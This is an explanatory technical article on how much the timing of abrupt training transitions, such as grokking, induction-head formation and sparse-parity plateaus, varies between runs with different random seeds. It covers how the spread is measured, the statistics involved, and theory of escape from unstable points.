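# How much the timing of training transitions varies between runs with different random seeds

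## Transition times, random seeds and how the spread is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run changes the weights over thousands or hundreds of thousands of small steps. At each step, an optimizer takes some examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are) and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss usually falls smoothly for much of a run, but some abilities appear abruptly. The relevant loss or accuracy barely changes for a long stretch, called the plateau, and then the network gains the ability within a short window. This abrupt change is called a transition. The random seed is the number from which the software generates a run's random choices. If a researcher repeats the run with a different seed, the transition may come much earlier or later, or may not come before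 the run ends.

In the transition known as grokking, a network fits its training data early and generalizes much later. The usual task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113 there are 113² = 12,769 possible sums; the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. Training accuracy climbs to 100% quickly, while accuracy on the unseen sums stays near chance, sometimes for a very long time, before climbing to nearly 100%. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division under 384 combinations of settings, and the delay between fitting and generalizing ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that grokking plots often have a logarithmic time axis because the delays vary so widely. It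 also restricts the popular term "phase transition" to cases with an identifiable, measurable quantity that is small before the change and large after it. In physics, such a change becomes sharp only in a limit, such as infinitely many particles, and grokking experiments usually don't include such a limit.

A well-known transition in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier positions in a text, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the current token (a word or piece of a word) is "Ada", the head draws on the token that followed the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, and the later head uses that information to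 find a position whose preceding token matches the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked how much better their models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The advantage was below 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and roughly 0.4 nats after 5 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window, except in single-layer models, which never formed them.

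### What a seed controls

Several parts of a training run are random. The weights start at random values (the initialization), and the training examples come in a random order (the data order). Many experiments also split the examples randomly into training and test sets. Some use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. One seed can control all of these, or each can have its own. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), a study of how to adapt the language model BERT to small datasets, uses two random number generators, one for initialization and one for both data order and dropout.

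The seed changes different things in different studies, so their spreads in timing are not strictly comparable. Kataria's networks process the whole training set at every step, so there is no data order to vary, and the repeated runs differ in their initialization. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) starts every run from the same pretrained weights of an 11,856-parameter language model, and the seed sets the data split and the batch order. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, and the seed changes both the initialization and the data. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so two runs see different sequences, not just the same sequences in a different order.

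Numerical noise remains even when a researcher fixes every seed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the hardware or the number of processor threads. Training can amplify these tiny differences. When Ootani went from one thread to four and kept everything else the same, 49 of 300 seeds changed from grokking to not grokking or vice versa.

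### From a curve to a transition time

To compare runs one needs a single number from each. The usual choice is the first step at which some measure *m* crosses a threshold θ:

T = min { t : m(t) ≥ θ }

with the inequality reversed if *m* is a loss. Kataria takes the first step with test accuracy above 95%. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) instead fits an S-shaped curve to the accuracy and reads off the time at which the fitted curve is halfway up, which uses the whole rise and depends less on one noisy evaluation. For language models, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, give the model one fixed text and look for the first saved copy of the model whose most likely next token is the right one. They also checked that models which had once found the right token did not lose it again. Without some such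 check, a first crossing may be only a lucky fluctuation.

For sharp transitions, the choice of threshold has fairly little effect on the measured spread, provided that every run gets to the top of the climb. If a run's accuracy climbs from bottom to top within *w* steps, two thresholds on that climb give values of T at most *w* steps apart. Any delay from raising the threshold that all runs share cancels out of the spread, so only differences in the steepness of the climb can alter it. But some runs never get to the top. When Kataria raised the threshold from 85% to 99%, the number of runs that counted as grokking fell from 301 to 287, because the other 14 did not reach the higher threshold in the time allowed. Ootani, who classifies runs by whether their best test accuracy reaches 0.70, compared the same seeds on a CPU and on a GPU. Between 8 and 23 of 100 seeds had different outcomes on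 the two devices, depending on where the threshold lay between 0.6 and 0.8. Success rates near a borderline can thus be more sensitive to the threshold than times are.

### Standard deviation, logarithms and unfinished runs

Given transition times T₁, …, Tₙ from *n* seeds with mean T̄, the standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² / (n − 1) ]

and it has the unit of T, steps. That makes it awkward for comparing fast and slow settings. In one of Kataria's configurations five seeds grokked after 1,360 steps on average with a standard deviation of 114; in another the mean was 11,060 and the standard deviation 1,503. The second spread is thirteen times the first in steps. Dividing by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CV), which is 8.4% in the faster configuration and 13.6% in the slower one, a much smaller difference.

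Taking the logarithm of T has a similar effect. For small deviations, ln T ≈ ln T̄ + (T − T̄)/T̄, so the standard deviation of ln T is close to the CV. For large deviations the two measures differ, and the logarithm is usually the better choice. A run can be late by 300% of the mean but never early by more than 100%. On a logarithmic scale, a run that takes twice the mean time and one that takes half of it are equally far from the mean, and a few very late runs no longer dominate the result.

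A run that stops before its transition is censored, meaning that T exceeds the training budget by an unknown amount. Of the 356 runs that Kataria completed, 59 had not grokked when the budget of 150,000 steps ran out. Leaving such runs out makes transitions look earlier and more uniform than they are, because the missing values are all late ones. Using the budget as T is also wrong, though less so. In one of Kataria's fast configurations, four of five seeds grokked and the mean is 350 steps. That mean must exclude the fifth run, because counting it as 150,000 steps would have raised the mean above 30,000.

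Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods can be used here. Let f(t) be the probability density of T and S(t) the probability that T exceeds *t*. A finished run contributes f(Tᵢ) to the likelihood of a model, and a censored run contributes S(budget), because all we know about it is that T exceeds the budget. Kataria fitted a model of this kind to all 356 runs, and the settings affected timing in the same direction as in a fit to the finished runs alone. However, there are no data to determine the shape of f beyond the budget. Most such models also rely on the assumption that every run would eventually make the transition, which would be false for a run that has settled permanently into another solution. The median doesn't depend on what happens beyond the budget, as long as fewer than half of the runs are censored.

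### Why averaged curves mislead

Researchers often average the learning curves of several seeds step by step, but this is misleading when transitions are abrupt. Suppose that accuracy in each run is 0 before its transition time T and 1 afterwards. The average at step *t* is then the fraction of runs with T ≤ t. It rises gradually even though no single run does, and its slope reflects how much T varies between runs, not how fast any network learned. In one of Ootani's experiments, ten seeds jumped at epochs between roughly 320 and 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so their average climbs over about 440 epochs.

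Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace psychologists' objections to averaged learning curves for animals back to the 1930s. They recommend finding the point where each individual crosses a criterion, shifting the curves so that these points coincide, and only then averaging, which makes the sudden rise visible again. The method works equally well for networks, but there the discarded shifts are themselves the data of interest, because they are the transition times. A simpler option is to plot every seed separately. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) does this for its image classifiers, on the grounds that an averaged plot would show more fluctuation than any single run contains.

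The same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis is model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) considers tasks on which some seeds succeed and others fail at the same size. As models grow, the share of successful seeds and the mean score rise gradually, but the most common score jumps at the size where successful seeds become the majority. Someone who trains one model per size will probably see the jump.

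### The gaps between checkpoints

Researchers usually evaluate a network at intervals, or save copies, called checkpoints, to examine later, so T is uncertain by the length of the gap in which the crossing fell. Kataria's figures seem to show this effect. In one configuration, all five seeds have T = 300. Another has a mean of 420 and a standard deviation of 45, which is what four runs at 400 and one at 500 would give. Both results are consistent with an evaluation every 100 steps. If so, the zero spread in the first configuration means only that all five runs crossed in the same interval.

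The gaps between checkpoints are much wider in Pythia, the family of openly released language models on which van der Wal and colleagues built their runs. Pythia has 154 checkpoints: step 0, every power of 2 from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step up to the end at step 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues place T at the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. This removes the bias towards late values caused by using the first successful checkpoint, but it doesn't remove the scatter. If the true T is equally likely to lie anywhere in a gap of length Δ, the error has a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or about 289 steps for a gap of 1,000.

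Whether that is much depends on when the transition happens. At step 100,000 an error of 289 steps is 0.3%. In the gap between steps 1,000 and 2,000 it is 19% of the midpoint, and the early checkpoints at powers of 2 are no better, since each gap is again a doubling. As long as the true spread is wide compared with the gap, the two variances add:

measured variance ≈ true variance + Δ²/12

A measured standard deviation of 500 steps on the 1,000-step grid therefore suggests a true one of about 408, and a measured 300 suggests about 80. This correction fails when the true spread is narrower than the gap between checkpoints. All seeds may fall into one interval and show no spread, or two seeds that differ by 20 steps may fall on either side of a checkpoint and appear 1,000 steps apart.

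Pythia's checkpoints are poorly spaced for timing the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their own models. Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so this window corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400, where Pythia has only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. Differences of a few hundred steps between seeds would mostly be invisible. Olsson and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their larger models, for which they had only 15 points in time, and they warn that two changes that seem to coincide are weaker evidence at such a resolution.

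### How little a few seeds say

A standard deviation from a handful of runs is a rough estimate. If T (or better, ln T) follows a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval for σ as a multiple of the measured *s*. The last column of the table applies these multiples to a measured CV of 8%, the median that Kataria reports for ten configurations with five seeds each. This calculation leaves out the smaller uncertainty in the mean.

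| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit | True CV if the measured CV is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.28 × s | 4% to 50% |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.87 × s | 5% to 23% |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.83 × s | 6% to 15% |
| 30 | 0.80 × s | 1.34 × s | 6% to 11% |
| 100 | 0.88 × s | 1.16 × s | 7% to 9% |

With five seeds, the upper limit is almost five times the lower one. Two groups that each measure the same quantity with five seeds could get results that differ by a factor of two through chance alone. The true spread can also be much further above the measured one than below it, because a small sample easily misses the rare late run, and skewed distributions make this worse. Pooling ten configurations with five seeds each gives 40 degrees of freedom and narrows the limits to 0.82 and 1.28, but this is valid only if all ten share the same true CV, which configurations near the edge of grokking probably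 do not.

Success rates are also uncertain when there are few runs. If all of ten runs make the transition, the true rate could still be as low as 69.2%, since at that rate ten runs would all succeed about 2.5% of the time. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports this interval, 69.2% to 100%, with its own statements about "100% of runs", and gives 78.1% to 99.2% for 28 successes in 30. Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between two groups of ten seeds as noise. Comparisons are more precise when both conditions use the same seeds, so that each run is paired with one that has the same data split and batch order.

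### Crossing initializations with data orders

Ten seeds that change everything at once, as in the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, give an estimate of the total spread and no hint of where it comes from. A crossed design does better. The researcher picks several initializations and several data orders and trains a network for every combination, which fills a grid with one initialization per row and one data order per column. The result in row *i* and column *j* (ln T, say, or a final accuracy) then breaks up into

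yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the effect of the initialization averaged over data orders, bⱼ is the effect of the data order averaged over initializations, and cᵢⱼ is the remainder. If the rows and columns are independent random draws, then Var(y) = Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c). A large Var(a) would mean that some initializations transition early with nearly any data order, whereas a large Var(c) would mean that early transitions depend mostly on the particular pairing of initialization and data order, so knowing the initialization alone would help little in predicting the timing.

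Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, ran this design on BERT with 25 initializations of its final layer and 25 data orders, giving 625 runs for each of three small datasets, and used a 15 by 15 grid for a larger one. They measured accuracy and similar scores, not timing, but the calculation would be the same for T. On one dataset, in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation over all runs was 0.069. It averaged 0.066 among runs with the same initialization and 0.067 among runs with the same data order. Dividing each average by 0.069, squaring the result and subtracting it from 1 gives a rough share of the variance, about 9% for initialization alone and 6% for data order alone. Averages of standard deviations tend to be slightly low, so both shares are, if anything, too high. The remaining 85%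 or so belongs to the term *c*.

That term combines the interaction between initialization and order with noise that neither seed controls, and one run per cell isn't enough to separate them. This limit applies to Yang and Park (2026), *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, who crossed ten initializations with ten data orders, trained all 100 networks from scratch, and measured accuracy on a later fine-tuning task. The score of an original pairing was almost uncorrelated with how its initialization did with other orders (−0.12) or how its order did with other initializations (0.02). Yang and Park take the grid as evidence of an interaction, but numerical noise could produce much the same pattern. Separating the two would require repeating cells with both seeds fixed and only the numerical environment changed, for example the number of threads, and measuring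 how much the results vary.

A run that is censored because it ends before its transition leaves an empty cell in the grid, and these gaps tend to cluster in the rows and columns with the latest transitions. Averaging only the remaining cells makes the slowest initializations look faster than they are and underestimates Var(a). A crossed study of timing therefore needs either training runs long enough for nearly all of them to transition or a survival model with row and column effects.

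## How a small random difference at the start becomes a difference in timing

Timing differences between seeds are easiest to understand in a network small enough that we can solve its training exactly. One such network is a single neuron with d inputs, whose weights form a vector w of length 1. The labels depend on the input only through one hidden direction w*, also of length 1, which the neuron has to find. Theorists call this a single-index model. The overlap m = w · w* measures how far training has come. It is 0 when the weights are at right angles to the hidden direction and 1 when they match it.

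In many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction, so the initial overlap is small. It is close to m(0) = Z/√d, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. With d = 10,000 inputs, its size is typically around 0.01, though about 8% of seeds start below 0.001 and 5% above 0.02.

These differences barely affect the loss. *Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the label is the square of the input's component along w*. The loss above its minimum is proportional to 1 − m², so an overlap of 0.1 lowers it by only 1% and an overlap of 0.5 by 25%. The loss curve therefore shows a plateau while m grows a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1.

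### Exponential growth turns ratios into delays

In this task the pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap, as long as the overlap is small:

dm/dt = λm, so m(t) = m(0)·e^(λt)

The size of the overlap therefore reaches a threshold θ at

T = (1/λ) · [ln(θ√d) − ln|Z|]

The absolute value is there because −w* solves this task as well as w* does. The seed affects λT only through ln|Z|, which has a mean of −0.635 and a standard deviation of π/√8 ≈ 1.11. So λT has a mean of ln(θ√d) + 0.635 and a standard deviation of 1.11, which does not depend on the dimension d.

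With θ = 0.5 and d = 10⁴, λT is 4.55 ± 1.11, a CV of 24%. With d = 10⁸ it is 9.15 ± 1.11, and the CV falls to 12%. The mean grows because a typical start is smaller in a higher dimension and takes longer to grow. The standard deviation stays the same because the ratio between a large start and a small one doesn't depend on the dimension, and under exponential growth the delay depends only on that ratio. For example, a start that is ten times smaller adds ln(10)/λ ≈ 2.3/λ to T.

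Transition times have a longer tail on the late side. About 26% of seeds have |Z| below 1/3, but only 0.3% have it above 3. The probability that |Z| falls below a small value z is roughly 0.8z, so late runs become about 2.7 times rarer with each further delay of 1/λ. The linear equation ignores the slowdown in growth as m approaches 1. This slowdown occurs at the same overlaps in every run, so it shifts all the transition times by nearly the same amount and barely changes their spread.

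Converting time to training steps requires the learning rate γ. In Arnaboldi and colleagues' scaling, one unit of time is d/γ steps and, if the labels contain no errors, λ = 4(1 − 6γ). Learning is fastest at γ = 1/12. At that rate, with d = 3,000 and θ = 0.5, the linear formula gives about 71,000 steps with a standard deviation of 20,000. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises these to about 315,000 and 89,000. The CV is 28% in both cases because it depends only on d and θ.

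### Annealed and quenched exit times

Arnaboldi and colleagues define the exit time as the moment when the loss above its minimum has fallen by a fraction r. Without noise, each starting point leads to exactly one trajectory, but the exit time is still a random variable because the starting point is random:

t = ln[ r·d/Z² + (1 − r) ] / (2λ)

They distinguish two average exit times, named after averages in statistical physics. To get the annealed exit time, they replace Z² with its mean, 1, and solve for t. To get the quenched exit time, they solve for t at each starting point and average the results. The quenched time is always at least as long as the annealed time, because unlucky starts delay the exit by more than lucky starts speed it up.

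For large d, the difference is 0.635/λ. In the example with 3,000 inputs and the fastest learning rate, the annealed time is about 60,000 steps and the quenched time about 71,000. The quenched time is the one to compare with an average over seeds. The annealed time is the exit time of a run with |Z| = 1. This is the peak of the distribution of exit times, but 68% of seeds exit later. A theory that gives only the annealed time would therefore predict too early an exit for most runs, even if its equations were exactly right.

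### Noise during training

So far the initialization has been the only source of randomness. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses one or a few random examples, and these push the overlap about as well. Near m = 0 the equation becomes

dm = λm dt + σ dB

where B is a random walk in continuous time (Brownian motion) and σ sets the strength of the noise. Its solution is

m(t) = e^(λt) · [ m(0) + σ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λs) dB(s) ]

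The factor e^(−λs) gives early noise the most weight, because it has the longest time to grow. The integral term soon settles at a normally distributed value with variance σ²/(2λ). The noise therefore acts like a second random draw added to the initial overlap, and their sum determines the timing. This sum is also normal, so the standard deviation of T across seeds remains 1.11/λ. The noise changes only the mean of T, which falls by ln(1 + dσ²/(2λ))/(2λ) because the sum is typically larger in magnitude than the initial overlap alone.

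Arnaboldi and colleagues compared simulated runs with d = 3,000 that all began at the same point. The noise spread the trajectories out, but the exit times changed little, and they conclude that randomness in SGD does not help a network leave the plateau. This conclusion is about how long the escape takes, and it does not show that the differences between seeds come mainly from the initialization.

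This follows from their noise estimate, which is σ² = 48γ/d for error-free labels. The noise therefore contributes 6γ/(1 − 6γ) times as much variance to the effective start as the initialization does. At the fastest learning rate, γ = 1/12, the two contributions are equal. The mean of T then falls by 0.35/λ, or about 9% in the example above, which agrees with their finding, but only half of the variance in the effective start comes from the initialization.

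The initialization's share of the variance in T is smaller still. If it supplies a fraction q of the variance in the effective start, then the initial overlap by itself accounts for a fraction

[ arcsin(q) / (π/2) ]²

of the variance in T. For q = 1/2 this is one ninth. Even at γ = 0.01, where q is 94%, it is only 61%. The latest runs are those in which the initial overlap and the noise nearly cancel, and neither of them reveals this without the other. A crossed grid of initializations and data orders would assign such cases to the interaction term, although in this model the two contributions simply add up before the logarithm.

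Mathematicians had studied escape from an unstable point long before, in work unrelated to neural networks. *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium* (Bakhtin, 2008) refines Kifer's 1981 result that a system starting exactly at the unstable point, with noise of strength ε, leaves after a time close to (1/λ)·ln(1/ε). *Noisy heteroclinic networks* (2007) works through the linear equation used here and derives the same logarithmic time. *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem* (2011) recounts a proof that the difference between the exit time and this logarithmic time has a limiting distribution. Weaker noise therefore delays the escape without changing the spread of escape times, just as a higher dimension does.

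The late tail is exponential, as it is when the randomness comes from the initialization alone. Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai (2018), in *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line*, prove that if a system has not yet left a small interval around the unstable point, its position is close to uniformly distributed over that interval. Growth at rate λ stretches this distribution, so after a further time s only a fraction e^(−λs) of it still lies inside.

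### When growth starts more slowly

How quickly a small overlap grows depends on the task. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, classify single-index tasks and similar problems by an integer k, the information exponent. It is the degree of the first term that does not vanish when one expands the expected loss in powers of m around m = 0. Without noise, a small overlap then follows

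dm/dt = c·m^(k−1)

The exponent k can depend on seemingly minor details of the label function. If the label is x³, where x is the input's component along w*, then k = 1. If the label is x³ − 3x, then k = 3. If the label is x², then k = 2, which gives the exponential growth above.

For k = 1 there is a constant pull towards the solution and no real plateau. T is (θ − m(0))/c, so its CV is 1/(θ√d), or 2% for d = 10⁴ and θ = 0.5. For k of 3 or more, solving the equation gives

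T ≈ d^((k−2)/2) / [ (k − 2)·c·|Z|^(k−2) ]

Now T is proportional to a power of the initial overlap rather than to its logarithm. Increasing d multiplies every transition time by the same factor, so it does not change the relative spread. The standard deviation of ln T is 1.11·(k − 2). The 95th percentile of T is about 31 times the 5th for k = 3, and about 980 times for k = 4.

The CV is not a usable measure here because the mean of T is infinite. The probability that T exceeds *t* falls too slowly, only as t^(−1/(k−2)). Any finite sample of seeds has a CV, but its value depends mostly on the run that transitions last and doesn't settle with more seeds. Percentiles and the spread of ln T remain well defined.

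This calculation leaves out gradient noise, which matters a great deal in the early phase. Ben Arous and colleagues analyze SGD that uses a new example at every step, and they point out that the noise in a single step is larger than the systematic part of the update. The noise partly cancels over many steps. In their scaling, its accumulated effect after *t* steps is of order δ√t/d, where δ sets the step size. They choose δ small enough to keep this effect below the typical initial overlap of 1/√d for the whole run. Under that condition, the noise-free formula should describe most seeds reasonably well.

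The noise-free approximation fails for the unluckiest seeds, where |Z| is so small that the accumulated noise exceeds the initial overlap. The noise then moves the run away from zero long before noise-free growth would. This cuts off the extreme end of the tail and makes the mean finite, but the timing still varies widely among ordinary seeds. The argument requires some noise at m = 0. Ben Arous and colleagues warn that without an assumption of this kind, a run that starts exactly there can stay trapped forever.

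The formula also assumes that the initial overlap has the right sign. For even k the sign makes no difference, by symmetry. For odd k, half of all seeds start with the wrong sign, and the overlap is pulled back towards m = 0, with a pull that weakens as it gets closer. Ben Arous and colleagues exclude these starts from their theorems. In an experiment they would appear as very late runs or as failures within the budget, although they differ from the other runs only in the sign of a tiny initial overlap.

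SGD needs on the order of d examples for k = 1, roughly d·ln d for k = 2 and roughly d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 2, it uses nearly all of them to reach a noticeable overlap, and the remaining descent takes only on the order of d examples. In the paper's simulations, with d = 3,000 and four runs per plot, runs from random starts differ visibly from one another and from the noise-free curve. Runs that start with an overlap of 0.5 all stay close to that curve, for both k = 2 and k = 3. T therefore varies between seeds mainly because of what happens on the plateau.

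### Escape by chance alone

A different explanation of plateaus is that the network makes no gradual progress during them. Suppose that at every step it has the same small probability *h* of finding the solution. Then the probability that T exceeds *t* is e^(−ht), so T has an exponential distribution. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/h, which makes the CV 100%. The most likely time for a transition is the beginning, and a run that has been on the plateau for a long time is no more likely to find the solution at the next step than a new run.

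Noise-driven escape from an unstable point differs from chance alone. Noise causes the first displacement, but that displacement takes time to grow, so hardly any run can transition very early. The table compares the mechanisms for θ = 0.5. Its last column gives the median further wait for a run that is already very late.

| Mechanism | CV | 95th percentile ÷ 5th | Median further wait of a very late run |
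|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth, d = 10⁴ | 24% | 2.1 | 15% of the mean T |
| Exponential growth, d = 10⁸ | 12% | 1.4 | 8% of the mean T |
| Slower start, k = 3, without noise | undefined | about 31 | as long as it has already waited |
| Chance alone | 100% | 58 | 69% of the mean T |

We can't distinguish a slower start from pure chance by a wide spread alone, since both give ratios of several tens. The earliest transitions are more informative. Under pure chance, 5% of runs succeed within the first 5% of the mean time. With either kind of growth, the earliest possible transition is much later, because even an unusually large initial overlap has to grow. Histograms over many seeds, such as those for networks that learn the parity of a few hidden bits, can show whether such early successes occur.

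A few seeds are not enough for such a test. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports a waiting time on the plateau of 10,867 ± 3,349 steps from three seeds and describes variability of this size as expected for escape from a saddle (a point where the loss is flat to first order but falls in at least one direction). The measured CV is 31%, but with three seeds the 95% interval for the true CV runs from about 16% to more than 190%, if T is roughly normal, so the result is compatible with both exponential growth and pure chance. The paper also lists only settings where all three seeds converged within 50,000 steps, which leaves out settings with very late runs and makes the spread look smaller. Its result for the mean wait is stronger. In single runs, doubling the dataset from 10,000 to 20,000 examples raised the wait from about 1,600 to about 3,950 steps.

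### Many units and the first to escape

Real networks have more than one unit that could learn a solution. Suppose *n* units start with independent overlaps, the overlaps all grow at the same rate λ, and the transition happens when the first one reaches the threshold. T then depends on the largest of *n* draws of |Z|. The largest of many draws is bigger than a typical draw and varies less, so transitions happen earlier and at more similar times across seeds. The table gives the result for exponential growth with d = 10⁴ and θ = 0.5.

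| Independent units | Median λT | 5–95% range of λT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 3.31 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.92 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 2.69 | 0.31 |

The first few units have most of the effect. A hundred units shorten the median wait by about a third and narrow the range by a factor of seven. Adding another 900 reduces both only slightly further.

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of independence for a network with one hidden layer. The network has p hidden units and is trained to reproduce the output of a teacher network with p* hidden units. The lengths of the weight vectors adjust first. On the plateau that follows, each overlap grows exponentially and independently of the others, and the unit that happened to start with the largest alignment determines when the network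 escapes. If the learning rate grows in proportion to the width p, the growth rate depends only on the teacher.

Bocchi and colleagues focus on how little a wider network shortens the wait. For a teacher with three units and initial overlaps of about 0.01, their formula for the average loss implies that an infinitely wide network would halve its loss only 6.5% sooner than a three-unit network. Width should reduce the spread much more. The loss in their model depends on the sum of all squared overlaps, which varies even less than the largest single overlap. If 100 independent squared overlaps contribute equally to the loss, the 5–95% range of λT is about 0.23, compared with 0.47 for the first unit to cross.

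The simulations by Arnaboldi and colleagues support this indirectly. They averaged over many starting points at different widths and found that the annealed and quenched formulas agree for wide networks but differ by a constant for narrow ones. The formulas differ only because some starting points are more favorable than others, so the gap disappears when that variation does. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) proves a related bound for a total overlap that starts at order r/d, the expected size of a sum of r terms, each a squared overlap of order 1/d. The total reaches a fixed threshold within a number of steps of order ln(d/r) divided by the learning rate. The probability that the total starts too small for this guarantee is at most C·e^(−cr), so it shrinks quickly as r grows.

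### When the units are not independent

This argument assumes that any one unit is enough. If the transition requires all of them, the slowest unit sets T, and more units widen the spread instead of narrowing it. With 100 units, the 5–95% range of λT is 4.05, compared with 3.44 for a single unit. Many abilities probably fall between these two cases. Pythia models have many attention heads that could become induction heads, which favors a narrow spread, but each also depends on a suitable head in an earlier layer.

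Hidden units can also get stuck on a plateau as a group. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) recounts an analysis of a plateau on which every hidden unit has the same overlap with every unit of the teacher. No unit can escape on its own, because progress requires the units to become different from one another. Small initial asymmetries between them grow exponentially until the units differ enough to escape, so the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the initial asymmetry. Adding units to such a network does not add independent chances of an early escape, as was assumed for the table.

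Layers can depend on each other too. Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, analyze a network with two layers that each have to find a hidden direction. The overlap ρ of one layer drives the growth of the overlap χ of the other, and vice versa. In its simplest form, with equal rates and without error terms, this is

dρ/dt = aχ, dχ/dt = aρ

The sum ρ + χ grows exponentially at rate *a* while the difference ρ − χ shrinks, so both layers make the transition together. The time of this transition varies as much as it would for a single unit, with a 5–95% range of 3.44/*a*. With two independent units, the time of the first transition would have a range of 2.06/*a*. Dai and Bruna prove that the full system, trained by SGD, acquires substantial overlaps after at most order d·(ln d)² examples.

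With more layers the spread should widen further. A companion paper with the same main title, *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026), considers a training objective under which each layer's overlap grows at least in proportion to the product of all the others. If K overlaps are about equal, each follows dm/dt = c·m^(K−1), the same equation as for a task with information exponent K. With two layers, growth is exponential and the spread in timing is fixed. With three, growth starts more slowly and the timing has a heavy tail. The paper's guarantee also requires the initial overlaps to have the right pattern of signs and to be sufficiently balanced. Given the right signs, the probability of a sufficiently balanced start stays above a fixed value as d grows, but the proof does not cover seeds that fail either condition.

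## Separating initialization, data order and numerical noise

In the single-neuron model, the initial overlap and the noise from random examples add up to an effective start, which sets the transition time. Researchers can test whether real networks behave this way by varying one source of randomness while holding the others fixed. The clearest such experiment on timing uses the sparse parity task.

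Each input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the network has to learn which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A wrong triple gives no hint about the right one, because its product matches the label exactly half the time, even if two of its three bits are correct. Accuracy therefore stays at about 50% until the network's output depends on all k relevant bits together.

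In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, from single neurons to small transformers, with fresh random examples at every step. Almost all of them showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. Two of the paper's experiments on timing are evidence that training isn't a random search for the right set of bits, even though a partly correct answer doesn't improve accuracy.

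### A million transition times

In the first experiment, Barak and colleagues ran 10⁶ random trials and plotted histograms of the transition times. The histograms have heavy upper tails, so some runs took far longer than the median, but no run succeeded in significantly fewer steps than the median.

Under blind search, or any other process that escapes by chance alone, successes would be most frequent at the start. If each step tested one of 19,600 triples at random, about 50 in a million runs would succeed on the first step and about 10,000 within the first 196 steps, which is 1% of the mean time to success.

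If hidden units searched independently, a network with a thousand times more units would finish about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 unit to 3 million, with 1,000 runs per setting, and found no such speedup. Greater width mostly shortened the tail of late runs, as one would expect if the first unit to escape determines when a run finishes.

### Same initialization, different batches

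In the second experiment, several runs started from the same initial weights but drew different random batches of 128 examples. Their transition times clustered tightly, whereas runs from different initializations had clearly different times. Under blind search, the transition time would depend on luck in the batches drawn after initialization, so runs with the same initial weights should differ as much as unrelated runs do. Barak and colleagues show the clustering in plotted loss curves but don't report how much of the variance initialization explains.

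The gradient at the starting weights offers an explanation. Take one neuron with weights w and output σ(w·x), trained to make its output agree with the label y. The average update to weight i is proportional to

E[ y · xᵢ · σ′(w·x) ]

Multiplying y by xᵢ gives a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because y already contains xᵢ and xᵢ² = 1. If bit i is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. For a ReLU neuron, σ′ is 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a weighted vote over all the bits. Such a vote usually correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. The relevant weights therefore move faster than the others from the first step, although this does not yet show in the loss or accuracy.

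Barak and colleagues prove that this advantage is of order n^(−(k−1)/2) when all starting weights have the same size. For other random weights they computed it numerically, and its size varied between draws. Some initializations therefore pull more strongly towards the solution than others, which would explain the clustering. In some of their settings, unlucky initializations made the times so variable that they reported the 10th percentile instead of the median.

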